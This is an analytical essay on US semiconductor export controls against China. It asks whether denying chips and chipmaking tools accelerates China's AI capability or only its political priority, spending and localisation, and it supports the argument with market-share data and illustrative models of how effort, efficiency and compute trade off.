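# Does technology denial speed up a rival's AI progress or only its effort?

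## What can accelerate when a country is denied technology

Technology denial means blocking a country's access to technology, mainly through export controls, which are laws that require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used these controls to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated aims are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, limit the AI work that depends on them, and maintain the United States' lead.

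Critics argue that US export controls speed up China's technological development. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told reporters in Taipei that export control had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development" (Fortune, 2025). A few months earlier, after AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook stock markets, the think tank Brookings published an argument that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress in AI. Chinese experts cited in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, said that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

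Huang's claim was about energy and state support, the Chinese experts' claim was about which chips Chinese firms buy, and Brookings's claim was about AI itself. "Acceleration" can mean that a government gives a field higher priority, that a country spends more on it, that domestic products replace foreign ones faster (localisation), or that the country's best AI systems approach or pass the world's best sooner (frontier capability). Priority, spending and localisation can all rise without the country's AI systems improving any sooner than they would have anyway.

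The difference between more effort and faster progress matters for proposals for an AI halt, an international agreement to stop developing AI beyond a set level, because countries could deny chips to an unwilling state to press it to join. Denial may still gain time if it only makes that state try harder, but it defeats its own purpose if it leads the state to develop frontier AI sooner.

### Chips, tools and the controls on them

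AI chips perform huge numbers of calculations at once, which suits them to training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first developed for computer games. A country's compute, the computing power it has available for AI, depends largely on its stock of these chips and what its firms can rent abroad. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explained that only a few companies can make AI chips and that the memory is also in short supply.

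Nvidia designs its chips and has a foundry make them. A foundry is a factory that produces chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's most advanced is the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes processors for Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend AI chips.

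Foundries in turn depend on chipmaking tools, the machines that lay thin films on a silicon wafer, etch them, and print circuit patterns on them with light. The printing step is called lithography, and its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and each costs more than $100 million, as Chris Miller noted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Engineers label each generation of chipmaking, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and call the old ones "legacy" nodes.

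A ban on chips cuts a country's compute directly, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits its ability to make its own chips. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, argued that sweeping chip controls were hastening China's ascent, but praised the controls on tools, especially EUV machines, as a far more effective way to slow it.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, dates the present era of controls to April 2018 in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024. The main steps are these:

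- April 2018: The United States restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm.
- 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2020 it extended the controls to chips that any firm, anywhere, made for Huawei with American technology.
- July 2019: At American urging, the Dutch government cancelled the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020.
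- October 2022: The United States moved from single firms to the whole country, with controls on advanced AI chips and on the tools to make them. Japan and the Netherlands then tightened their own rules on tools.
- October 2023: The controls grew to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: High-bandwidth memory and more kinds of tools came under control, and 140 more organisations went on the Entity List.
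- 2025: Washington first required a licence for the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, then in August approved its sale in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip by the description in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
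- January 2026: The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, under the policy in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- November 2026: A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, that will go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too. The purpose, BIS (2026) stated, is to stop firms from getting round the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

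China's shortage of Nvidia chips in late 2026 is due partly to American rules and partly to China's own choice to favour domestic suppliers. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China although it held some licences, and that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of these chips to enter from Hong Kong.

### Four meanings of acceleration

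Political priority is the easiest of the four to document, because researchers can count leaders' speeches on self-reliance or date central government orders. In speeches after April 2018, Xi Jinping and others treated the ZTE case as a turning point, according to CSIS, and in the following years Beijing directed local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip sector. This record doesn't show whether the orders produced anything. It also has to be compared with the period before 2018, when China had already set targets for replacing foreign chips and tools. A government may also talk more about self-reliance because its supply has worsened, so the number of speeches can rise in bad years as well as good ones.

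The research and development (R&D) figures that firms report are a usable measure of spending. Allen collected them for the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chipmaking tools. Their R&D spending grew very fast from 2015 on, both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. The figures omit Huawei's tool-making subsidiaries and Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, an important lithography firm. They also include some unrelated work, since Naura, one of the eight, gets about 18 percent of its revenue from batteries and solar equipment.

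Even a perfect spending figure would measure only inputs. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have sat unused. He suggests that state-owned firms may have bought chips for political reasons after the controls made the chips' importance clear, though he calls the evidence for this weak. If they did, denial led to extra spending that achieved little.

Denial can also reduce spending. After the November 2026 rule, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Analysts in the same report by Kok and colleagues expected the rule to make self-reliance more urgent, so spending does not necessarily rise with priority.

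The domestic share of a market is a natural measure of localisation. CSIS calculated that Chinese firms supplied 9.6 percent of the chipmaking tools that customers in China bought in 2023; the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 percent. Neither percentage shows that almost all of those tools served legacy nodes. The measure can also mislead when a country is denied technology, because the domestic share rises when foreign sales fall, even if domestic output stays the same. Suppose a country buys 900 foreign chips and 100 domestic ones in a year, then loses access to 800 of the foreign chips. The domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent, although domestic factories make no more chips than before and the country gets 200 new chips instead of 1,000.

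Huang said in Taipei that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent at the start of the Biden administration to 50 percent, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, later put the share at 55 percent for 2025. Huang offered the fall as a sign that the controls had failed. But a ban on a company's best products will normally cut its share whether or not its competitors improve, so to judge whether the controls failed, one would also have to know how many chips the Chinese firms made and how good they were.

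Frontier capability matters most for AI policy. The usual measure is the capability gap, the number of months by which a country's best AI systems trail the world's best on standard tests. The gap doesn't measure scale. A country may train an excellent model but lack the chips to serve it to many users. Miller points to DeepSeek, which restricted access to its service for software developers after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it was short of compute.

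The gap also doesn't show where the compute came from. Miller judged in July 2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. In the same article, he judged that the controls on tools had kept China a marginal producer of AI chips. An American official estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 in 2025, whereas China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. Both judgements can hold because good Chinese models ran largely on American hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service, DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rules. Scarcity may well have taught the company to economise, but it worked with chips that the controls had at first allowed, which makes DeepSeek weaker evidence for the view in the Brookings article.

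### Three comparisons

Each of the four quantities can be compared with the country's own past, with the path it would have followed without the denial (the counterfactual), or with the world frontier, which keeps moving. People who disagree about whether the controls "worked" are often making different comparisons.

Comparing a country's progress with its own past is the simplest test but the least informative, because AI methods improve everywhere and almost any country with a serious AI industry will be moving faster than it was. It is also hard to say when the "before" period ends. In 2019, Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory-chip maker, began removing American products from its supply chain, which took the full-time work of more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to the company then, and Allen writes that it acted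 because it feared future ones. A comparison that starts on the day a control took effect would count that effort as normal growth.

Whether denial caused a speed-up depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Miller suggests that if the 2019 EUV sale had gone through, SMIC would probably have bought many more such machines with state financial backing, and might now be a close second to TSMC in advanced chips. Each step is plausible, but is a guess about what firms and officials would have done. Allen warns against quick judgments, noting that China rose to the top in solar cells and electric vehicles without American export controls. Fast Chinese progress in a controlled industry therefore does not by itself show that the controls caused it. Allen also does not claim that controls would have stopped China in either industry.

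Whether a country is catching up depends on how fast the world frontier moves, and denial may change that too. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that American and allied firms lose Chinese revenue that would have paid for their own research, which would slow the leaders. Miller sees an opposite effect, because a strong SMIC would have made advanced chipmaking less profitable and Western firms would have invested less. Allen's figures show little sign that toolmakers lost revenue up to 2024. Sales to China by the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers grew faster than their sales elsewhere, most likely because Chinese buyers were stocking up ahead of further controls, a boost that could not last.

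An invented example shows how far the three comparisons can diverge. On the day denial begins, a country's best AI system scores 100 on some scale of capability, and the world's best scores 110. The country had been gaining 8 points a year. Under denial it gains 10, partly because it tries harder and partly because AI methods are improving everywhere. Without denial it would have gained 13. The world's best system gains 15 a year throughout.

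| Path | Points gained per year | Score after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Country, at its old pace | 8 | 124 |
| Country, under denial | 10 | 130 |
| Country, without denial | 13 | 139 |
| World frontier | 15 | 155 |

The country is now improving 25 percent faster than before, but its distance from the frontier has grown from 10 points to 25. At the frontier's pace of 15 points a year, the gap has grown from 8 months to 20. Without denial, it would still have grown, to 16 points or about 13 months. So 9 of the 15 points of lost ground are due to denial, and the other 6 are due to the frontier's faster pace.

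If the country would instead have gained only 9 points a year without denial, it would have reached 127, and denial has accelerated it by 3 points. Its actual score, its past and its distance from the frontier are the same in both cases, so even the best data on them cannot distinguish the two. Any conclusion depends on an estimate of the country's pace without denial.

### Desire and localisation

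Allen distinguishes effort from result in one industry, chipmaking tools. He accepts that the controls made China want domestic suppliers more, citing the speeches after ZTE, the changes in policy and the campaign at Yangtze Memory as strong evidence. But he writes that this is "not the same thing as saying that export controls caused accelerated indigenization" (localisation), which "depends upon more than just desire".

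Until October 2022, a Chinese toolmaker could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts legally. The controls of 2022 and 2023 took much of that away. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased the desire to localise but left this outside help in place, while the later ones removed the help when desire, and the ability to put more money to good use, were already close to their limit. If so, the early controls may well have sped up localisation and the later ones slowed it. That would explain why R&D growth eased after 2021, but so would the stockpiling of foreign machines, which would have reduced factories' need for Chinese ones for a while. Allen says his data cannot settle the question.

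His distinction leaves open whether the controls slowed localisation overall. He concludes that they have helped and hindered Chinese firms in different ways at different times. But he argues that China's greater desire for a technology does not mean it will have it sooner. Similarly, making more chips at home does not necessarily mean building better AI.

In November 2026, demand for chips exceeds supply. Chinese AI firms that had relied on overseas data centres for roughly 30 percent of their compute now have strong reasons to look for it at home. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

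## How denial raises political priority, spending and demand for domestic products

Chinese buyers now queue for domestic chips, but for decades many avoided them. Although chips had featured in every five-year plan since 1991, American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, which surveyed the industry as it stood in 2021, reported that Chinese companies left to themselves bought the best technology available, whatever its origin. Official pressure to buy Chinese had "shown mixed results". Denial changed this in three steps: leaders came to see dependence as more dangerous, the state added money and purchasing rules, and customers began to buy domestic products they had previously refused.

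### Leaders reassess the risk

Beijing had regarded American technology as a security threat since 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed US companies' role in government surveillance, according to Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* (May 2021). The ZTE case of April 2018 showed that Washington could also cut off a large Chinese company's supplies by administrative order. Firms not subject to the order drew the same conclusion. Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said a month later that even very advanced mobile payments could not compete without devices, chips and operating systems. Allen cites the remark alongside Xi Jinping's speeches.

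After a meeting in April 2018, the government also began a five-year project to build "secure and controllable" supply chains. According to American Affairs, the project aimed to replace foreign hardware and software, most of it American, in critical information systems.

The risk looked larger to Chinese technology firms as Washington put more Chinese companies on the Entity List. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts an average of 10 Chinese companies a year joining the list from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Washington listed many of them for helping Russia evade sanctions, so the totals overstate the pressure on the chip industry, but they still show that listing had become common.

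### The state adds money and purchasing rules

A short American ban in 2025 is an unusually clear example of spending that followed denial. In May, Washington restricted exports to China of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, and lifted the restriction within weeks. CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to domestic software companies and that its urgency outlasted the ban. CSIS does not say how much money moved, but the sequence suggests that Beijing was responding to a possible future ban as much as to the current one.

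Denial can change what a government spends on as well as how much it spends. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell wrote for CSIS in 2025 that Beijing had long put most of its chip money into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would stay available, and that it has since committed large sums to domestic research. China has had large state chip funds since 2014, so it is hard to separate spending prompted by denial from spending already planned.

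Purchasing rules directly require chipmakers to buy some of their tools from domestic vendors. A Chinese chip executive told Nikkei Asia that by 2021 everyone in the industry understood that domestic vendors had to supply at least 30 percent of the tools in a new or expanded chip factory, though the rule did not appear in any official document. By late 2025 the unwritten minimum was 50 percent. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that chipmakers seeking state approval for new capacity had to prove through their procurement tenders that they met it.

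Similar rules applied to chip buyers. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, describe a November 2025 order requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

### Customers change what they buy

The change in customers may be the most important of the three steps, because a chipmaking tool becomes reliable largely through use. Its maker needs a working factory that will run the machine, report its faults and wait for repairs. The factory risks spoiled wafers during a trial, while much of the benefit of an improved machine goes to the toolmaker and to rival factories. A manager at one Chinese chipmaker told Nikkei Asia that domestic factories had used only the tools that Samsung and Intel used, and asked who would bother with local machines that might harm quality. Subsidizing the toolmaker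 does not remove this obstacle, because even a cheap machine needs a factory willing to risk its output.

The threat of denial can lead a factory to switch to an inferior domestic tool. Let *c* be the yearly cost of using that tool, *L* the loss if the foreign supplier disappears, and *p* the chance of that happening in a given year. Switching pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is $5 million and *L* is $200 million. A factory that puts the risk at 1 percent expects to lose $2 million a year by staying with the foreign tool, which is less than *c*, so it stays. At 10 percent it expects to lose $20 million, so it switches, even though the domestic tool has not improved and the state has paid nothing.

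Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell make a similar historical argument in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. For decades the Chinese government pressed firms to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally performed better. The controls meant that firms might also lose access to foreign chips. They argue that the controls are "coordinating customer demand and utilization within China" with the plans and output of Chinese suppliers, and that this matters more than the extra impetus to state policy. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) likewise holds that without the controls Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

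Early orders fit this account. In 2021 an executive at Kingstone, a Chinese toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia that the company was fully booked for the year and that many of its peers were too. Hwatsing, which makes polishing machines and had been "a third choice at best", was by then selling to SMIC and other leading chipmakers.

But purchasing rules tightened in the same years, so higher sales alone do not establish whether factories switched because they feared losing foreign suppliers or because officials told them to. Shivakumar and colleagues think the gains were probably in equipment for older, mature nodes. Allen explains that American policy continued to allow foreign sales for those nodes, so many of these factories had not lost their foreign suppliers. They bought Chinese tools because they expected to lose those suppliers, because the state required it, or because the tools had become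 good enough.

Fear of American controls also helped other foreign suppliers, because part of the Chinese response to denial was to switch to them. *China Semicap*, a Bernstein study by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), reports that Chinese chip factories have put removing American tools ahead of removing all foreign ones. From 2018 to 2024, the Chinese revenue of Japan's Tokyo Electron grew by 25 percent a year, compared with 12 percent for Applied Materials and 15 percent for Lam Research, two American competitors.

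### Yangtze Memory prepares for a ban

Yangtze Memory's 2019 campaign is the best-known case of a company acting on a threat alone. Unnamed sources told Nikkei Asia that a team of over 800 had been working for two years and had not finished. Its members traced the origin of everything on the production lines, down to screws and bearings, then did the same for their suppliers' suppliers. The company scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, rating American parts the most dangerous, followed by Japanese, European and Chinese ones. Its engineers inspected suppliers' factories to verify the origins they had reported. Managers raised the target for domestic tools almost every month, hoping to build a "Plan B" production line free of American control.

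Meanwhile Yangtze Memory kept building production lines with American equipment. It also stockpiled vulnerable parts in a warehouse it owned jointly with SMIC and other chipmakers. The review had found no immediate domestic replacement for high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers and several other components. A Bernstein analyst told Nikkei Asia that Yangtze Memory would "definitely" keep buying from American suppliers if it could.

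Yangtze Memory denied the story, saying it was committed to the global supply chain and did not want to exclude partners from "any specific region" (Pan, *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report*). The denial is weak evidence, because an admission could have led to the sanctions the company feared. An executive at another Chinese memory maker told Nikkei Asia that the best course was to "keep our head low". Still, the figure of 800 comes from anonymous sources.

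After Washington's cut-off in October 2022, three American equipment suppliers almost immediately halted shipments and services to Yangtze Memory, some employees with US citizenship left, and construction plans for a new factory fell into disarray, according to Che and Liu in *‘De-Americanize’*. Three years of preparation had not made the company independent. *Tech war*, by Pan and Cao, reported that state-backed investors then provided $7 billion and that Yangtze Memory placed large orders with Naura and other domestic toolmakers. Four years after the cut-off, the company was aiming for 70 percent domestic tools and still depended on foreign ones for advanced memory, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

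A company threatened with a ban has a reason to prepare, and still has the time and supplies to do so. Before October 2022, Yangtze Memory could develop Chinese alternatives while it kept producing with American machines. Allen concludes more generally that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy, including Chinese investment in substitutes, but few of its strategic benefits. That conclusion needs some qualification, because the 2022 ban still seriously damaged Yangtze Memory even though the company had expected it.

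Yangtze Memory is also an unusual case because central government officials supervised it and a national chip fund owned 24 percent of it. Its campaign may therefore reflect Beijing's fears more than those of an ordinary private firm.

### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Shivakumar and colleagues put the domestic share of China's market for chipmaking tools at about 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened, and report a rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Most of the apparent near-quadrupling from Allen's figure of 9.6 percent for 2023 comes from a change in what the figures count.

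Allen's figure is a share of the money spent, while the 25 and 35 percent appear to be shares of machines. Those two percentages come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, by way of TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes them as shares of the tools installed in Chinese factories. In the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, 이 (2026), in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reported that Chinese tools made up about 23 percent of spending in 2025 and 35 percent of installed machines.

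Other estimates are close to the spending figure. Lin and colleagues put the domestic share at 16 percent in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts it at 8 percent in 2021 and 23.2 percent in 2025.

| Source | Measure | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Value of tools bought in China | 9.6% in 2023 |
| Lin and colleagues | Self-sufficiency in wafer-processing tools | 16% in 2024, 21% in 2025 |
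| Yole Group | Localisation rate | 8% in 2021, 23.2% in 2025 |
| 이 | Spending on new tools | about 23% in 2025 |
| 이 | Machines installed in factories | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 |

Bernstein's own series rose by only 6 percentage points in two years, from 15 percent in 2023. On Yole's figures the share nearly tripled in four years, which is fast growth but much slower than a comparison of Allen's figure with the association's would suggest. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites the consultancy Deloitte China for a 35 percent share of a Chinese market worth $55.9 billion. If that percentage is a share of the number of machines, reading it as a share of spending overstates Chinese toolmakers' sales by nearly $7 billion.

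The two measures differ because Chinese tools are cheaper and factories adopt the simpler kinds first. If the 23 and 35 percent figures covered the same machines, the average Chinese machine would cost about 55 percent as much as the average foreign one.

Unless factories scrapped many foreign tools, the 35 percent Chinese share more plausibly describes machines installed during the year than all machines in the factories. For the Chinese share of all machines to rise from 25 to 35 percent in a year, the total number would have had to grow by at least 15 percent if every new machine were Chinese, and by two thirds if half were.

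Shivakumar and colleagues add that the 35 percent exceeds a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. According to Allen, however, that target applied to tools for nodes of 20 to 14 nanometres. The 35 percent is an average over all nodes, so we cannot tell from it whether China met the target.

The growth is concentrated in a few kinds of tool. Domestic firms supplied 31 percent of dry etching tools, which carve patterns into the wafer, and 27 percent of deposition tools, which lay down thin films, in 2025, according to Bernstein. Their share was 13 percent in doping, which adds impurities to change how silicon conducts, and 10 percent in process control, which finds defects. Their share of lithography tools was still in the low single digits.

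World market shares follow a similar order. In 2025, Chinese firms held 12.6 percent of the market for polishing tools, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent for deposition and 0.2 percent for lithography, according to *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET had noted in 2025 that polishing tools are less complex than other fabrication tools, and that China's share of them had risen from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023.

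TrendForce relays a much higher domestic share for lithography, 18 percent, but this is almost certainly not a share of spending. ASML, the dominant supplier, earned 36 percent of its 2024 revenue in China, according to *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (Caixin Global, 2025). If China buys about a third of the world's lithography machines by value, an 18 percent domestic share would give Chinese firms 6 percent of the world market, thirty times CSET's figure. Domestic supply may be starting to improve, as China has reportedly begun to make its own immersion lithography machines, one step below EUV (Chen, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026). The 2015 plan had called for them before 2025.

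### Wasted and misread effort

Some of the extra effort went into things other than better domestic technology, and stockpiling is the best-documented example. In July 2024 the chief executives of the toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Allen concludes that many of the machines were probably still awaiting installation. Later sales support the executives' account. Lin and colleagues found that the Chinese revenue of ASML and of KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, grew by about 30 percent a year from 2018 to 2024 and then fell in 2025. Chinese competitors were too weak in both fields to explain the fall, so customers had most likely bought early.

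State-owned enterprises provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, so the state probably bore much of the cost. This spending counts as effort, but it goes to foreign firms and lowers domestic toolmakers' share of the market. Some of it is still useful, because a stock of machines and spare parts lets a factory keep working after a ban.

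There is also good evidence of duplication. The head of an industry association said in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that dozens of domestic firms now make key equipment for every step of chipmaking, with no major differences between their products. Duchâtel and colleagues describe local governments building overlapping chip clusters.

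Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by 14 to 49 percent, but most did not improve their gross margins. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the two largest jumps in profit mainly to items unrelated to selling equipment. The number of firms that entered the market chiefly to collect subsidies is much less certain, because ordinary price competition also squeezes margins. Many Chinese analysts regard the surplus as deliberate, because competition eliminates the weaker firms and leaves strong ones.

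The evidence on idle data centres is weaker. The 80 percent of AI chips reportedly unused is an upper limit. In AI Frontiers, Miller considers political buying as an explanation but thought the evidence for it weak. He also suggests that state-owned telecoms companies ran many of the sites badly and that many medium-sized centres were too unstable to serve AI models, which would explain idle chips even without export controls. The reports date from mid-2025, before the shortage of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many chips are idle now.

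Announced funds can exaggerate effort because the money may arrive late. Officials have been slow to pay out the $47 billion third phase of the national chip fund, partly because earlier corruption scandals made them cautious, according to American Affairs' 2026 article. The article gives an informed account of an opaque system, but it is not an audit. Actual orders are a more reliable measure of effort. State-backed bodies placed 421 orders for domestic lithography tools and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in all, according to public procurement data cited by TrendForce. The average order was about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000), a tiny fraction of the price of an EUV machine, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple machines.

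Official and commercial statements are the weakest evidence, and they can mislead in either direction. Some exaggerate, as when a writer at a Shenzhen industry association's think tank summed up the controls as "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration". That message encourages Chinese firms and also suggests to Washington that its policy is futile. Duchâtel and colleagues find that self-confidence matters in China "even as a posture", and that people there are expected to keep their doubts from foreigners. In 2024 China's chip industry association advised its members to be careful when discussing the industry with foreigners.

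Other statements understate effort, as Yangtze Memory's denial probably did. References to the "secure and controllable" project have disappeared from several Chinese websites, which suggests that the project was more than a show for foreign audiences.

Remarks that go against the speaker's apparent interest deserve more trust. In late 2020 Wei Shaojun, a leading adviser to the Chinese chip industry, warned that enthusiasm for "All Made in China" was "getting too hot". In 2025 Zhang Xin, a researcher at a Beijing university, argued that China's progress in domestic chips was strategically irreversible, but conceded that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 could temporarily slow their adoption.

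## When extra effort makes up for lost inputs

Money, purchasing rules and orders for Chinese tools are inputs. Whether they give a country AI as good as it would have had without technology denial depends on how much compute it lost and how well effort can replace compute. A simple model shows how much extra effort the country would need. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not describe China.

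### The break-even condition

Let *C* be the capability of a country's best AI systems, *E* its national effort, *K* its compute, and *A* its efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from given amounts of the other two:

C = A × E^a × K^b

The exponents *a* and *b* set how strongly capability responds to each input. If *b* is 0.5, doubling compute multiplies capability by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

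Denial raises *E* and cuts *K*. Suppose for now that *A* stays the same. Let *e* be the new effort divided by the old, and *k* the share of compute that remains. Capability holds steady when e^a × k^b = 1, which gives

e = (1/k)^(b/a)

If compute halves and *b* is twice *a*, effort must rise by a factor of 2^2, so it must quadruple. The requirement changes greatly with the ratio of the exponents:

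| Compute left | Effort needed if b/a = 0.5 | If b/a = 1 | If b/a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| One fifth | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that Chinese firms hit by a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses raised their R&D spending by 49.1 percent relative to similar firms. If national effort rose by that much, it would make up for losing 18 percent of compute when b/a is 2, 33 percent when it is 1, and 55 percent when it is 0.5. It would therefore more than offset a halving of compute when b/a is 0.5 but fall far short when b/a is 2. The figure is only a rough guide, because the firms had lost various imported goods rather than compute.

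The formula makes a favorable assumption about effort, that enough of it can replace any loss. If AI instead needed effort and compute in fixed proportions, a country that had them in balance and lost half its compute would lose half its capability, however hard its engineers worked.

### Efficiency gained under pressure

Critics of the controls often argue that scarcity raises *A*. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on Cold War export controls and their lessons for China, suggests the chip controls may be accelerating Chinese innovation because firms short of chips write more efficient code and learn to combine different types of chip.

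To include this in the model, let *a* be 0.25 and *b* be 0.5, and again halve compute. If efficiency, *A*, doesn't change, effort must quadruple. If *A* rises by 10 percent, effort must rise to 2.7 times its original level, and if *A* rises by 20 percent, to 1.9 times. A 41 percent rise in *A* makes up for the loss without any extra effort. With 49 percent more effort, the country would still need *A* to rise by 28 percent. These results depend on the size of the exponents as well as their ratio. If *a* and *b* were both half as large, a 20 percent rise in *A* would more than make up for the lost compute without extra effort.

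With *b* at 0.5, a 41 percent rise in *A* is equivalent to getting twice as much out of every chip. Efficiency gains forced by denial can therefore reverse the answer, but only if the country would not have made them anyway. Developers with plenty of chips also look for efficient methods, because these let them train better models on the same hardware.

Some of the gain may also come from ordinary catching up. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, estimated that China's best developers might need four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same results. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods and another to the use of data, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview with him. Closing that gap would double capability in the model, more than enough to offset a halving of compute. But Chinese firms could have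 closed part of it with or without the controls, by adopting methods already in use abroad, so only the part that denial brought forward counts as acceleration.

Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek publishes many of its own, so better-supplied rivals can use them too. If *A* rises by the same percentage in both countries, the new methods make the denied country more capable without changing its relative capability, which still depends only on effort and compute.

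### How long recovery takes

A country may lose compute at first and then expand domestic supply faster than it would have done without denial. Suppose its compute would have doubled every year. Denial leaves it with one fifth as much, but its compute then grows 2.5-fold a year. It gains on its counterfactual by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year, and draws level after *t* years, where 1.25^t = 5. So

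t = ln 5 / ln 1.25 ≈ 7.2 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Compute left at the start | Years to recover at 2.2-fold growth | At 2.5-fold | At 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 7.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| One fifth | 16.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| One tenth | 24.2 | 10.3 | 5.7 |

If denial cuts a country's compute to one fifth but raises its annual growth from twofold to 2.5-fold, the country needs 7.2 years to reach the level it would have had without denial. A cut to one tenth adds about three years. If the cut is to one fifth but growth is only 2.2-fold, recovery takes almost ten years longer than at 2.5-fold. If growth under denial is no faster than twofold, the country never catches up. It must also keep up the faster growth throughout, and 2.5-fold growth for 7.2 years means expanding compute about 740-fold.

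Even then, the country has done less computing in total than it would have without denial. It makes up that shortfall after about eight and a half years.

More effort and better methods can restore a country's AI capability before its compute recovers. When b/a is 2, a lasting 49 percent increase in effort has the same effect as about 22 percent more compute, which shortens the recovery of capability from 7.2 to 6.3 years. Methods that double the output of each chip shorten it to 4.1 years, provided the country would not have found them otherwise. Together, the added effort and the methods shorten it to 3.2 years.

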